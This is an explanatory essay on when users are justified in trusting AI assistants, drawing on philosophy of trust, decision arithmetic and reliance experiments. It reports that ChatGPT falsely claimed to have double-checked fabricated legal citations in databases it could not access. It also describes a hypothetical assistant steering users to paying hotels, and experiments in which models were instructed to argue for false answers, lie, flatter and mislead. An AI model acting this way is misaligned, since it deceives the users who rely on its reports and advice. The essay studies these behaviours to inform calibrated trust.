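# Justified trust in AI assistants: what evidence users need

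## What makes a user's trust justified

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, is a general-purpose AI system that answers users in ordinary language and may also carry out tasks for them, such as booking a flight or paying a bill. People ask these systems about tax, medicine, law and their personal problems. Often they ask because they do not know the answer, so they cannot easily tell a good reply from a bad one. They usually know even less about the developer, the company that builds and runs the assistant. Experiments can measure how much people trust such systems. Whether that trust is justified is a separate question, and philosophers studied versions of it long before chatbots, asking when people should trust doctors, eyewitnesses, scientists and encyclopedias.

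### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of what they trust. An assistant is trustworthy for a task if it deserves trust for that task, whether or not anyone trusts it. Both are specific to a task, so a user may be right to trust an assistant with the wording of a letter but wrong to trust it with a drug dose.

Reliance requires less than trust. A user relies on an assistant when they act on its output, whatever they believe about its motives or values. Someone who relies on a bus expects it at eight because it has come at eight before, and is annoyed when it doesn't. Someone who trusts a friend to drive them expects goodwill or a kept promise, and may feel betrayed if the friend doesn't come. Overreliance means acting on an assistant's output when it is wrong or when the evidence does not warrant it. Calibration is how closely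 users' trust in an assistant matches how often it is right.

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) also discusses confidence, a concept taken from the philosophical literature. A patient who has never met the surgeon has no view of the surgeon's motives, but may still be confident of decent care because licensing, professional norms and the law govern what happens in a hospital. These guarantees reduce the need for trust, and the paper suggests that people should rely on them when the other party may have competing interests.

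### When trust is well founded

Manzini and her co-authors give the most complete account available of when users should trust the developers of AI assistants. They consider trust justified if it is "well-founded in light of the evidence presented". They work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so they are writing about trust in companies like their own employer.

One question is whether justification depends on the user's evidence or on the facts. Suppose a user has read favourable reports from several independent laboratories about an assistant with a defect that nobody has found. Her trust fits her evidence, but it is misplaced. Her neighbour picks an excellent assistant because he likes the logo, so he trusts a deserving assistant only by luck. Manzini and colleagues grant that what ultimately matters is whether the assistant deserves the trust. But users have only their evidence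 to go on, so under the definition justification depends on evidence, and only the woman's trust is justified.

The other question is whether good evidence makes trust permissible, by giving the user a positive reason to trust, or obligatory, so that a user who held back would be making a mistake. The paper adopts the permissive reading. Someone who chooses not to use a well-tested assistant for her tax return therefore makes no error of reasoning, though she may be worse off for her caution. The paper warns that unwarranted distrust can deprive people of help with education, work and health care, and that it may be concentrated among older people and communities that earlier technology has disadvantaged.

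The evidence has to support two kinds of trust in both the assistant and its developer. Competence trust is the belief that the assistant or its developer can do what users expect of it. Alignment trust is the belief that the assistant or its developer acts in line with the user's interests and values. Together these give four conditions, listed below with failures adapted from the paper's examples.

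| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It has the capabilities for what it is supposed to do. Failure: it manages the money of a user who knows too little about finance to notice its mistakes. | It acts in line with the user's values and interests. Failure: after training on a forum where lay people swap medical tips, it gives unsafe advice that sounds convincing. |
| Developer | It is able to build an assistant with those capabilities. Failure: it sells a health assistant without the expertise to show that the product is safe. | It has the skill, motives and commitments to build an assistant that serves the user. Failure: the assistant favours hotels that have paid for access to the user. |

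The lower row supports the upper one, because an assistant gets its capabilities and aims from the people who build it. Users know least about the lower right corner. Unlike the developer, they don't know what the assistant was trained to optimise or which safety checks the developer ran. Different kinds of failure can also look the same to users. A bad hotel suggestion may come from a weak system or from a paid placement, and the user can't tell which. Two complications remain even if all this goes well. "The developer" is often several companies, with one supplying the underlying model and another the product. The account also leaves open whose values an assistant should follow when a user's own wishes would harm the user or someone else.

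Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels. In design, developers should research how to keep assistants safe and aligned, and test both what the models can do and how people behave around them. In organisational practice, they should show how they work through published principles, internal review bodies, a framework for finding and reducing risks, testing teams separate from the builders, and monitoring after release. Third-party governance adds regulators, standards bodies and outside auditors, along with ways for users to seek redress.

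The argument for needing all three levels is that none is sufficient alone. Good design is not enough because large models sometimes surprise their makers, nobody can foresee every use, and an assistant that knows a lot about a person's life raises questions about the company that holds the data. Financial incentives and secrecy can undermine organisational practice. The paper cites the tobacco companies and the Volkswagen emissions scandal as cases where companies betrayed their customers, and notes that a company improves its reputation as soon as it signs up to a commitment but often loses little by breaking it. Even with all three levels in place, documentation is a signal of trustworthiness, not proof of it.

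Developers and governments can learn from this what to produce, but it helps users much less. Much of the documentation is meant for regulators and specialists, and the paper's claim that documentation can largely replace trust in the developer depends on someone having explained it properly to the public.

### Whether trusting a machine is a category error

Some philosophers reject talk of trusting AI altogether. *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, by Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, begins with an American couple who sued Google after Google Maps led them into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers injured and robbed them. On this view, the couple relied on the app but could not have trusted it in the proper sense. The argument draws on two theories of trust. Richard Holton holds that trusting someone means treating them as a person, open to praise and blame, and being ready to feel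 betrayed by them. Katherine Hawley holds that it means expecting them to honour a commitment. A program can't take on obligations to a user, and it seems absurd to say that it betrayed anyone. These philosophers therefore think the demand for trustworthy AI is confused, and that people should talk about reliability instead.

Stamatiou and Karakonstantis also try to explain why the confusion persists, which is the more original part of their paper. They argue that three features of voice assistants encourage users to regard them as they would a person. A voice assistant does so many different things that users can hardly name what they are relying on it for, its makers design it for sociable conversation, and it makes assertions without any sign of doubt.

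Manzini and colleagues agree that trusting an AI assistant may be a category error if trust presupposes inner states and motives in the machine. They offer two replies. First, trust in an assistant can be derivative, meaning that users trust the people who designed, tested or vouched for it, and those people do have motives and can break promises. Second, reliability in the philosophers' sense means law-like regularity, which opaque systems that learn from data and act with some freedom often lack. The resulting uncertainty is also a mark of trust, so the concept can apply to these systems.

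The reply that appeals to uncertainty seems weaker, because the weather is uncertain too and people don't trust it. The reply that appeals to the assistant's makers is stronger, because it shows that talk of good faith properly applies to them. It also suggests that the dispute matters less than the word "error" implies. Even if the sceptics are right, a user deciding whether to rely on the assistant and whether to trust the company needs the same evidence about what the system can do and whose interests it serves.

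*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") takes a middle position. It holds that trust comes in several forms and that one of them, an unquestioning attitude, fits machines. A person with this attitude stops asking whether a thing is doing its job. The paper borrows the idea from C. Thi Nguyen and adds a safeguard, epistemic vigilance, which is a standing readiness to start questioning again when signs of malfunction appear. This describes well how people use calculators and satellite navigation. But it depends on malfunctions having signs that users can notice, and there is a strong argument that chatbot malfunctions often have no such signs.

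### Judging a source one cannot check

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus examines five of the ways readers ordinarily decide whether to believe a stranger's claim online, and considers how well each works with a chatbot.

People ask whether a source has authority, and Magnus denies that a chatbot could have any. Its language model predicts the next word from patterns in a vast body of text, so in his view it models discourse but not the world the discourse is about. He gives the example of two lawyers whom an American judge fined in 2023 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting.

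People also judge expertise by writing style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn a subject along with its language. A model trained on existing text may learn the language without learning the subject.

Implausible content can justify rejecting an answer, but plausible content gives users little reason to trust one, since an assistant states guesses and settled facts in the same tone. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure label from the philosophy of science, one answer credited it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Users could reject that answer from the name alone, because the thesis is named for Rudner and Douglas, not Popper and Lewis.

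A reader can also test a source on topics they already know. This works with a human expert because it would be a strange coincidence if the expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's does. The test is less reliable for ChatGPT, which could give a decent answer on inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, and a wrong one on a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers mention. The remaining option is to compare sources. Asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, helps little, and a reader who is going to consult traditional sources anyway has little reason to start with the chatbot.

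Magnus also doesn't expect much from a published accuracy rate, because the rate would vary with the topic and wording of the question, and engineers may change the system between conversations.

Magnus's examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and some parts of his argument have aged better than others. The part about authority depends on what a model cannot represent or look up, which varied between products even then. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, describes Google's Bard (now Gemini) as able to search the web when ChatGPT could not. Magnus himself discusses a small model, trained only on records of Othello games, that formed an internal representation of the board. He answers that in a chatbot any such representation is part of a model of everything people say, so irrelevant talk can disturb it. That may be true,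 but it doesn't show that this happens often.

If a system writes equally well when it is right and when it is wrong, users cannot tell from the writing whether an answer is correct, however rarely the system makes mistakes. Heersmink and colleagues report that one of them asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1802, about three centuries too late. Nothing in the form of such a reply shows that it is wrong. The paper also says that ChatGPT's conversational manner, its use of "I" and its apparent pauses for thought encourage people to think it has a mind, which makes it harder to match trust to trustworthiness.

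A user who cannot judge an answer may still be able to judge its source. The problem of how to do so is an old one, and in Plato, Socrates wonders whether anyone but a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender. In the standard modern treatment, *Experts* (2001), the epistemologist Alvin Goldman imagines a novice facing two experts who disagree and lists five kinds of evidence that might favour one of them.

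Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" lists the experts' arguments as the first kind of evidence a novice can use to choose between them. A novice can seldom assess the premises of those arguments, but can watch how the experts answer each other. If one expert meets every objection and the other never does, that is some sign that the first knows the subject better. Speed and polish are weaker signs, because a skilled debater has them regardless of what he knows. An AI assistant also answers quickly and fluently on every subject, and its user rarely has a rival expert at hand to challenge it.

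The novice can also ask how many other experts agree with this one, and how they rate this expert. Degrees, licences and professional accreditation are ratings of this kind, since they record the judgement of people who already knew the field. An expert's conflicts of interest are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. A bias shared by a whole profession is much harder for an outsider to spot.

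The last kind of evidence is the expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a novice has. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers because a statement they can't judge at one time may be easy to judge at another. Hardly anyone today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner doesn't know what will fix it but can tell an hour later whether it runs. Such questions have so many possible answers that repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Once a novice has tested a few experts this way, they can use the results to judge the people those experts train and the colleagues they vouch for.

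An assistant's track record is strongest for tasks with results the user can see, such as a program that runs or a machine that starts. It is weak for advice whose results arrive years later or never become clear. It also goes out of date sooner than a human expert's, because a developer can change an assistant overnight under the same name. Goldman's inference from teacher to pupil does not guarantee that one version's record carries over to the next. A sceptic can add that using any of the five sources of evidence takes some expertise, for instance to know which credentials mean something. Goldman does not claim to have defeated the sceptic, and he calls his ending "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

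### When relying on an answer pays

A user does not need to be certain before acting. How sure they need to be depends on what a right answer brings and what a wrong one costs. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, G the gain from acting on a correct answer and L the loss from acting on a wrong one, and let leaving the answer alone count as zero. Acting on it without a check is then worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than zero only if

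p > L / (G + L)

How reliable an assistant must be before a user can justifiably rely on it unchecked depends on the stakes. In a hypothetical example, a cook asks an assistant to convert a recipe from cups to grams. A right answer is worth $10 to her and a wrong one costs her $10 in spoiled ingredients, so unchecked reliance gains her money on average only if the assistant is right more than half the time. She then asks whether she has to file a certain tax form. A right answer saves her $10 worth of time, but a wrong one brings a $990 penalty, so the assistant must be right more than 99% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time on both kinds of question, unchecked reliance gains her an average of $9 per recipe question and loses her an average of $40 per tax question.

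Checking changes the sum. A check that catches every error saves the expected loss (1 − p)L, so it is worth its cost c if

c < (1 − p)L

That limit is 50 cents for the recipe and $49.50 for the tax form. Spending $2 worth of time on a check is therefore wasteful for the recipe, but for the tax form it turns an average loss of $40 into an average gain of $7.50. The check must also cost less than pG, or she would do better to ignore the answer. The gain depends on how many errors the check catches. If it catches only half, the errors it misses cost her an average of $24.75, and she still loses money on average by using the tax answer.

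An assistant can be worth relying on even when it is usually wrong and the user hardly trusts it. For example, if a good suggestion for a party theme helps ten times as much as a bad one hurts, the assistant is worth using when more than 1 in 11 of its suggestions, or about 9%, are good.

The rule takes p as given, but most users do not know p. It also leaves out losses that the user would not recognise. If an assistant steers someone towards slightly more expensive products for years, that person may never notice a wrong answer. Evidence about alignment therefore matters even for an assistant that scores well on competence.

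### How much a piece of evidence is worth

For judging evidence there is a second piece of arithmetic, Bayes' rule in its odds form, and Goldman uses the ratio at its centre in his own analysis. Take two hypotheses: that an assistant is trustworthy for some task, and that it is not. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour mean a probability of 75%. When a piece of evidence comes in,

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if trustworthy) / P(evidence if untrustworthy)

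Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user starts at even odds that an assistant is trustworthy. If 80% of trustworthy assistants and 80% of untrustworthy ones are friendly, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a friendly tone should leave the user's odds unchanged. If the assistant passes a test that 90% of trustworthy assistants and 15% of untrustworthy ones pass, the ratio is 6, the odds become 6 to 1, and the probability that it is trustworthy rises to about 86%. A user who started at odds of 1 to 4 would reach only 60% after the same result.

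A high pass rate among trustworthy systems proves little by itself. The pass rate among untrustworthy systems matters more, but users almost never see it. That rate can also rise if developers learn to train for the test. If it goes from 15% to 60%, the same certificate raises a user's confidence that a system is trustworthy from 50% to only 60%.

The rule also shows when a second piece of evidence adds to the first. If a second test has the same pass rates, and its results are independent of the first test's within each group, passing both gives odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. If the second test is just the first under another name, the odds stay at 6 to 1. Goldman makes the same point about experts who agree. If a guru's thousand disciples believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. Even if a follower agrees with him only 80% of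 the time, that agreement adds nothing as long as it is equally likely whether the guru is right or wrong. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting how many experts hold a view is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions does not hold in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, a user who hears the same answer twice still has reason to ask where the second answer came from.

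If evidence is more useful when untrustworthy systems rarely produce it, it helps when the evidence is hard to fake. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) uses the term "trustworthiness cue" for anything in a system that contributes to a user's judgement of trust, from an accuracy figure to the look of the page. By its definition, a good cue is truthful, relevant to the system's real qualities, and likely to lead the people who see it to a well-calibrated judgement. In the paper's invented example of an app that suggests diagnoses, patients trust the product partly for its sleek design and chatbot form, which fail the test of relevance because they have no bearing on whether the diagnoses are right. A cue can also suit one user and mislead another. A doctor can examine the app's explanation of a diagnosis, while a patient may take the mere presence of an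 explanation as a sign of the app's ability.

Liao and Sundar draw on costly signalling theory to keep cues truthful. Biologists developed the theory to explain why animal signals stay reliable when many animals would gain by cheating. A signal lasts if it is too hard to produce for those who lack the quality it advertises. Displaying an accuracy figure takes a developer almost no time or money. Thorough documentation, certification by an established review board and a clean history of audits take years and money, so a developer with a bad product should find them harder to get.

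Costly cues of trustworthiness may shut out small firms, as their proponents acknowledge. Such cues also help users only if they burden untrustworthy companies more than trustworthy ones. An expensive advertising campaign doesn't, because a rich, careless company can buy one as easily as a rich, careful company can. A cue such as letting outsiders look for faults and publish what they find works better because it is riskier for a company with something to hide.

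### Four questions for any piece of evidence

These arguments come down to four questions that a user can put to anything offered as a reason to trust an assistant.

1. What claim does the evidence bear on? It may concern the assistant or its developer, competence or alignment, and one task or many. A score on a law exam bears on the assistant's competence in something like legal questions, and is silent about who profits from its advice.

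2. Would an untrustworthy assistant, or an untrustworthy company, produce the same evidence just as readily? If so, the ratio is close to 1 and the evidence should change nobody's mind, however impressive it looks.

3. Can an ordinary user obtain the evidence and read it? Justified trust depends on the evidence that the user has. A report that only specialists can follow may do the user some good through other people, if those people are independent and somebody passes on what they concluded, but then the user is trusting them as well.

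4. What does the evidence leave unsupported? Even an honest and legible piece of evidence covers a particular version of a system, on particular tasks, at a particular time, and a user deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know whether the case at hand falls inside those limits.

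## A record of right and wrong answers

The assistant's past answers are the evidence users can get most easily. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice has about an expert, and someone who uses the same assistant every day soon has hundreds of answers. But those answers form a track record only if the user knows which were right.

### How people respond to a record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adjust their reliance on a chatbot to its accuracy. Each participant first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence from 0 to 100%. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that students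 in a trial run got 47% of them right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, and to lie if that helped. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In every group it agreed with the participant in two of those four, so how often it agreed did not indicate how often it was right. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The table gives the share who chose the adviser's answer after the fifth conversation.

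| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser | Participants | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | AI | 123 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | AI | 128 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | AI | 106 | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | AI | 97 | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | AI | 140 | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Yes | Human | 123 | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, which gave participants feedback, they relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row, though 61% still took its answer. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce participants' reliance on the adviser.

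The researchers ran these two experiments at different times, and for the fifth conversation they chose a question on which the participant had little confidence, where people are easily persuaded. To address both problems, Experiment 3 randomly assigned its 420 participants to get feedback or not, and its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer in that conversation. With feedback, 67% of participants followed the adviser that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

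The 67% shows that calibrating trust to a record can go wrong. Those participants were almost sure of a correct answer, yet they abandoned it for the answer of an adviser with a perfect record. They were right to learn from the feedback, but a record of how often an adviser is right overall can't show whether it is right this time.

The other 217 participants in Experiment 3 saw a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. Hints persuaded 17% of participants, compared with 42% for conversations, but the source's record still had an effect. With feedback, 25% followed hints from a source that had always been right and 6% followed hints from one that had always been wrong. People seem to have learned how good the source was in much the same way from hints and conversations, but conversations were more persuasive, perhaps partly because of flattery.

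Experiment 4 compared AI and human advisers by pairing American adults, recruited online, with either GPT-5 or another participant. All participants received feedback. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser supported the participant's existing answer, people ended with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed, the gap was wider, at 83% to 50%. A perfect record also helped the AI much more than it helped the humans, for whom the difference could have been due to chance. But the human advisers had no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own first answer, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer an AI's advice to a human expert's.

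Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start, before it had any record with them. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost, not gained. The high starting point is clear, though participants may have brought that trust from using other chatbots. It is less certain that trust isn't gained. The planned test in Experiment 4 found no reliable rise in reliance on an always-right AI between the first and last conversations. However, the adviser was right at different rates in the conversations being compared, and one version of the analysis that corrected for this found a rise from 74% to 90%.

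In an analysis of all four experiments, participants who were 50% confident beforehand were about as easy to talk into a false answer as a true one. At 90% confidence, they were about 17 percentage points less likely to be talked into a false answer than a true one. But confidence is a poor safeguard, because participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

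In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, participants without feedback could partly distinguish the AI's true claims from its false ones. When it disagreed with them, they accepted its true claims 81% of the time and its false ones 48% of the time. But doubting some answers did not lead them to distrust the adviser that gave them, and by the fifth conversation they relied on the always-wrong adviser as much as on the always-right one.

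Even participants who had feedback couldn't tell why an adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, the researchers had told the always-wrong adviser to mislead, but these participants rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations for its false statements (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). A run of wrong answers is a reason not to rely on an assistant, but it doesn't show whether the assistant is incompetent or misaligned.

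### When people choose whether to ask

All of these participants had to hear from the adviser, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people decide whether to ask. They used seven puzzles from a test designed to prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

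In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

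The second figure overstates the assistant's influence, because the faulty answer was the intuitive one and some people would have given it anyway. A better comparison is with the group that worked alone, which solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant, whether or not they consulted it, solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident overall than those working alone (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of faulty answers rose.

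Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. The experiments support the claim that people adopt the AI's answers, but the lack of scrutiny is an inference, because someone who thinks hard, finds the explanation convincing and accepts it gives the same answer as someone who doesn't think at all.

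Their third study had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, though they still followed more than half of it. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Because participants got both the money and the feedback or neither, the effects of the two can't be separated. The combination also raised accuracy on a puzzle without the assistant from 42.4% to 64.2%, which suggests that people were trying harder in general.

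The assistant's record was of limited help to these participants because its errors were random. They could not use a wrong answer on one puzzle to predict whether the next would be wrong, so they had to judge each answer on its merits. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the always-wrong adviser stayed wrong through the first four conversations, so a participant who noticed the pattern could choose the opposite answer.

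### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a user does check an assistant's answers and finds no mistakes. How low can she take its error rate to be?

Let e be the probability that any one answer is wrong, and assume that it is the same every time and that each answer is independent of the others. The probability that n answers in a row are all right is then (1 − e)ⁿ. The error rate at which a run of that length would have only a 5% chance is found by solving

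(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

When e is small the solution is close to

e ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, an error-free run this long would happen less than one time in twenty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations, and advised using it for n above 30. Eypasch and colleagues took the rule from the 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" by the statistician Hanley.

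If a user checks 30 of an assistant's answers and finds no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is about 10%, at 95% confidence. After 100 answers without an error, the limit is 3%. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 checked answers if none are wrong, and about 470 if one is.

The participants who met an always-right adviser had seen it answer correctly four times. The approximation is too inaccurate for so few answers, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53% on the adviser's error rate. An adviser that picked at random between the two options would get four in a row right one time in 16. Four right answers were therefore weak evidence of the adviser's general accuracy, and weak grounds for abandoning an answer held with 95% confidence.

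The limit is the highest error rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions, and recommends combining the record with other knowledge. In the earlier tax example, a right answer is worth $10 and a wrong one costs $990. After 200 checks without an error, the limit is 1.5%, and at that error rate using the next answer unchecked would lose $5 on average. But if the user began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, Bayes' rule puts the chance of an error on the next answer at 1 in 202, or about 0.5%, and using it unchecked would gain her about $5 on average.

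The user's prior beliefs matter most when the record is short. After four right answers, she would put the chance that the next answer is wrong at 1 in 6. Someone who began by expecting one error in 20, and held that view as firmly as if it rested on 20 earlier answers, would put it at 1 in 24. After 300 right answers, their estimates would be nearly the same, at 1 in 302 and 1 in 320.

### Where the arithmetic fails

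O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook, limits the rule to events that are independent, have only two possible outcomes and have a constant probability. Everyday use of an assistant breaks these conditions in several ways.

A good record on one kind of task is weak evidence about another. Suppose a user has checked 300 answers, 270 about recipes and 30 about medicines, and found no errors. Her record supports an upper limit of about 10% on the error rate for medicines, not 1%, and only if her next question about a medicine resembles the last 30. If those concerned common painkillers and the new one concerns an interaction between two rare drugs, she has hardly any record for it. Repeating a question adds little, since ten copies of one answer are closer to one check than to ten.

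Rare errors may not show up at all. An assistant that gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 answers has a 74% chance of giving none in 300 answers, and one that gives it once in every 10,000 has a 97% chance. A clean record of 300 is therefore only 1.3 times as likely with the safer assistant, which would move a user from even odds to a 57% chance that theirs is the safer one. If a wrong answer does 10,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, relying on the assistant unchecked is worthwhile only when its error rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Establishing that from a clean record takes some 30,000 checks. No individual will do that many, and for stakes this high it makes more sense to check the answer itself.

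A clean record also means little if the user can't recognise errors. If she catches half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/n. If she catches one in ten, it becomes 30/n, so 300 answers that all looked right are compatible with an error rate of 10%. If she catches none, the record sets no limit. The participants in Jones and colleagues' Experiment 2, who had no feedback, were close to catching none. They rated how often the adviser had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave an average of 4.0 to the one that had been wrong all four times and 3.0 to the one that had been right every time.

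Finally, the developer may update the model, as happened during the research. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, but OpenAI had retired it by the fourth, which used GPT-5. On the questions that both models argued about, GPT-4.5 gave up its position in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, which covered both true and false answers. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, but when arguing for a false answer it used misleading statements more often, in 84% of conversations compared with 66%. The participants had changed too, so the model may not account for all of these differences. The figures also don't measure how often either model would be right if it chose its own answer. But they show how much an assistant's behaviour can change when its model is replaced, even if its task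 stays the same.

A user checks 300 answers from an assistant's old version and 20 from its new one, and finds no errors. From the new checks alone, she can be 95% confident only that the new version's error rate is below about 14%. The old record may still be useful evidence, because developers usually try to make the next model better. How useful it is depends on how carefully this developer tests its updates, which she can't learn from past answers.

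### What this means for giving users feedback

The experiments were artificial, which limits what they show about everyday use. Both teams used puzzles with one correct answer, but people also ask assistants for advice that can't be checked against an answer key. The participants in Jones and colleagues' first three experiments were psychology students at one American university. The fourth included a wider group of adults but gave all of them feedback, so only the student experiments support the finding that a record has no effect without feedback. Neither team let participants look answers up elsewhere, as many users would. The students also earned nothing for being right, and they had their five short conversations in one session, while real users may learn more over months.

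Instructing a model to argue for a false answer probably matters most. An assistant that makes a mistake in ordinary use hasn't been told to defend it and may correct itself when challenged, so real errors could be less persuasive than those in the experiments. But Jones and colleagues' always-wrong adviser gave four wrong answers in a row, and Shaw and Nave's was wrong about half the time. Users of an assistant that is wrong once in 50 answers have far fewer chances to learn that it makes mistakes.

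These limits affect the size of the results more than the basic reason for them. People can't learn from errors they don't know about, and outside the laboratory they often don't find out. Even when they know the outcome, it may be hard to tell whether the advice caused it. A failed job application, for example, has many possible causes besides the letter an assistant helped to write. Jones and colleagues suspect that quick, clear feedback is least common where overreliance would do most harm.

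Feedback therefore has to come from a source other than the assistant, and soon enough for the user to connect it with a particular answer. A user can get some by checking a sample of answers against a source she has reason to trust. A random sample is better than a selection of answers that look odd, because the errors she most needs to find are the ones that look fine. Thirty random checks without an error would suggest an error rate of no more than about 10% for the kind of question she sampled. Developers could help by recording outcomes where they exist, such as whether code passed its tests, keeping separate counts for different kinds of task, and restarting the counts when they change the model. Users would still need some reason to trust those counts. Neither team has tested feedback that is late, partial or from a doubtful source, which is the kind most people get.

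A visible score also carries a risk. In Experiment 3, four right answers out of four were enough for two-thirds of participants to follow the adviser's wrong advice. Displaying "4 out of 4 correct" could have the same effect, so the display should include a warning that an assistant that is wrong half the time would sometimes get the same score.

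## Confidence labels and source links

A track record shows how often an assistant has been right, but not whether a particular answer is right. Developers can accompany each answer with a statement of the assistant's confidence and links to pages meant to support it. Both bear on the assistant's competence and are easy to display. Their value depends on whether they accompany wrong answers as often as right ones.

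In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary users respond to confidence labels and source links. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all of them Americans who already used AI tools. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own AI assistant.

### What users think "85% confident" means

The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of an assistant that answered a question about a drug's side effects and displayed its confidence. All of them wanted to know how confident an assistant was, but they disagreed about what the confidence figure meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the assistant had already double-checked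 the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who reads 85% as a probability expects about one such answer in seven to be wrong. Someone who reads it as the share of the answer that is correct expects a mostly sound answer with a wrong sentence in it. Someone who reads it as "already verified" stops checking.

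In the survey, 79% of respondents rated it important to know when an assistant is unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-play and games. Yet asking the assistant for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often reported searching online or reviewing the sources the assistant gave.

### What the number should mean

Researchers who measure confidence treat it as a probability. An assistant's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the assistant is right. Of 100 answers labelled 80% sure, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the assistant is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

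A calibrated label would give users the value of p they need to apply the rule for relying on an answer. A label of 80% would be high enough for the recipe in the earlier example but far too low for the tax form.

Users can't easily test calibration themselves because the number of correct answers varies by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant would usually get between 72 and 88 right out of 100 independent answers labelled 80% confident. Out of ten such answers, it would usually get between six and ten right.

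A calibrated label can also be useless for deciding which answers to check. Suppose two assistants each answer 200 questions and get 160 right. One labels every answer 80%. The other labels half its answers 95% and half 65%, and is right at exactly those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated. A user with time to check 100 answers would find about 20 of the first assistant's 40 errors. With the second assistant, she could check the 100 answers labelled 65% and find 35.

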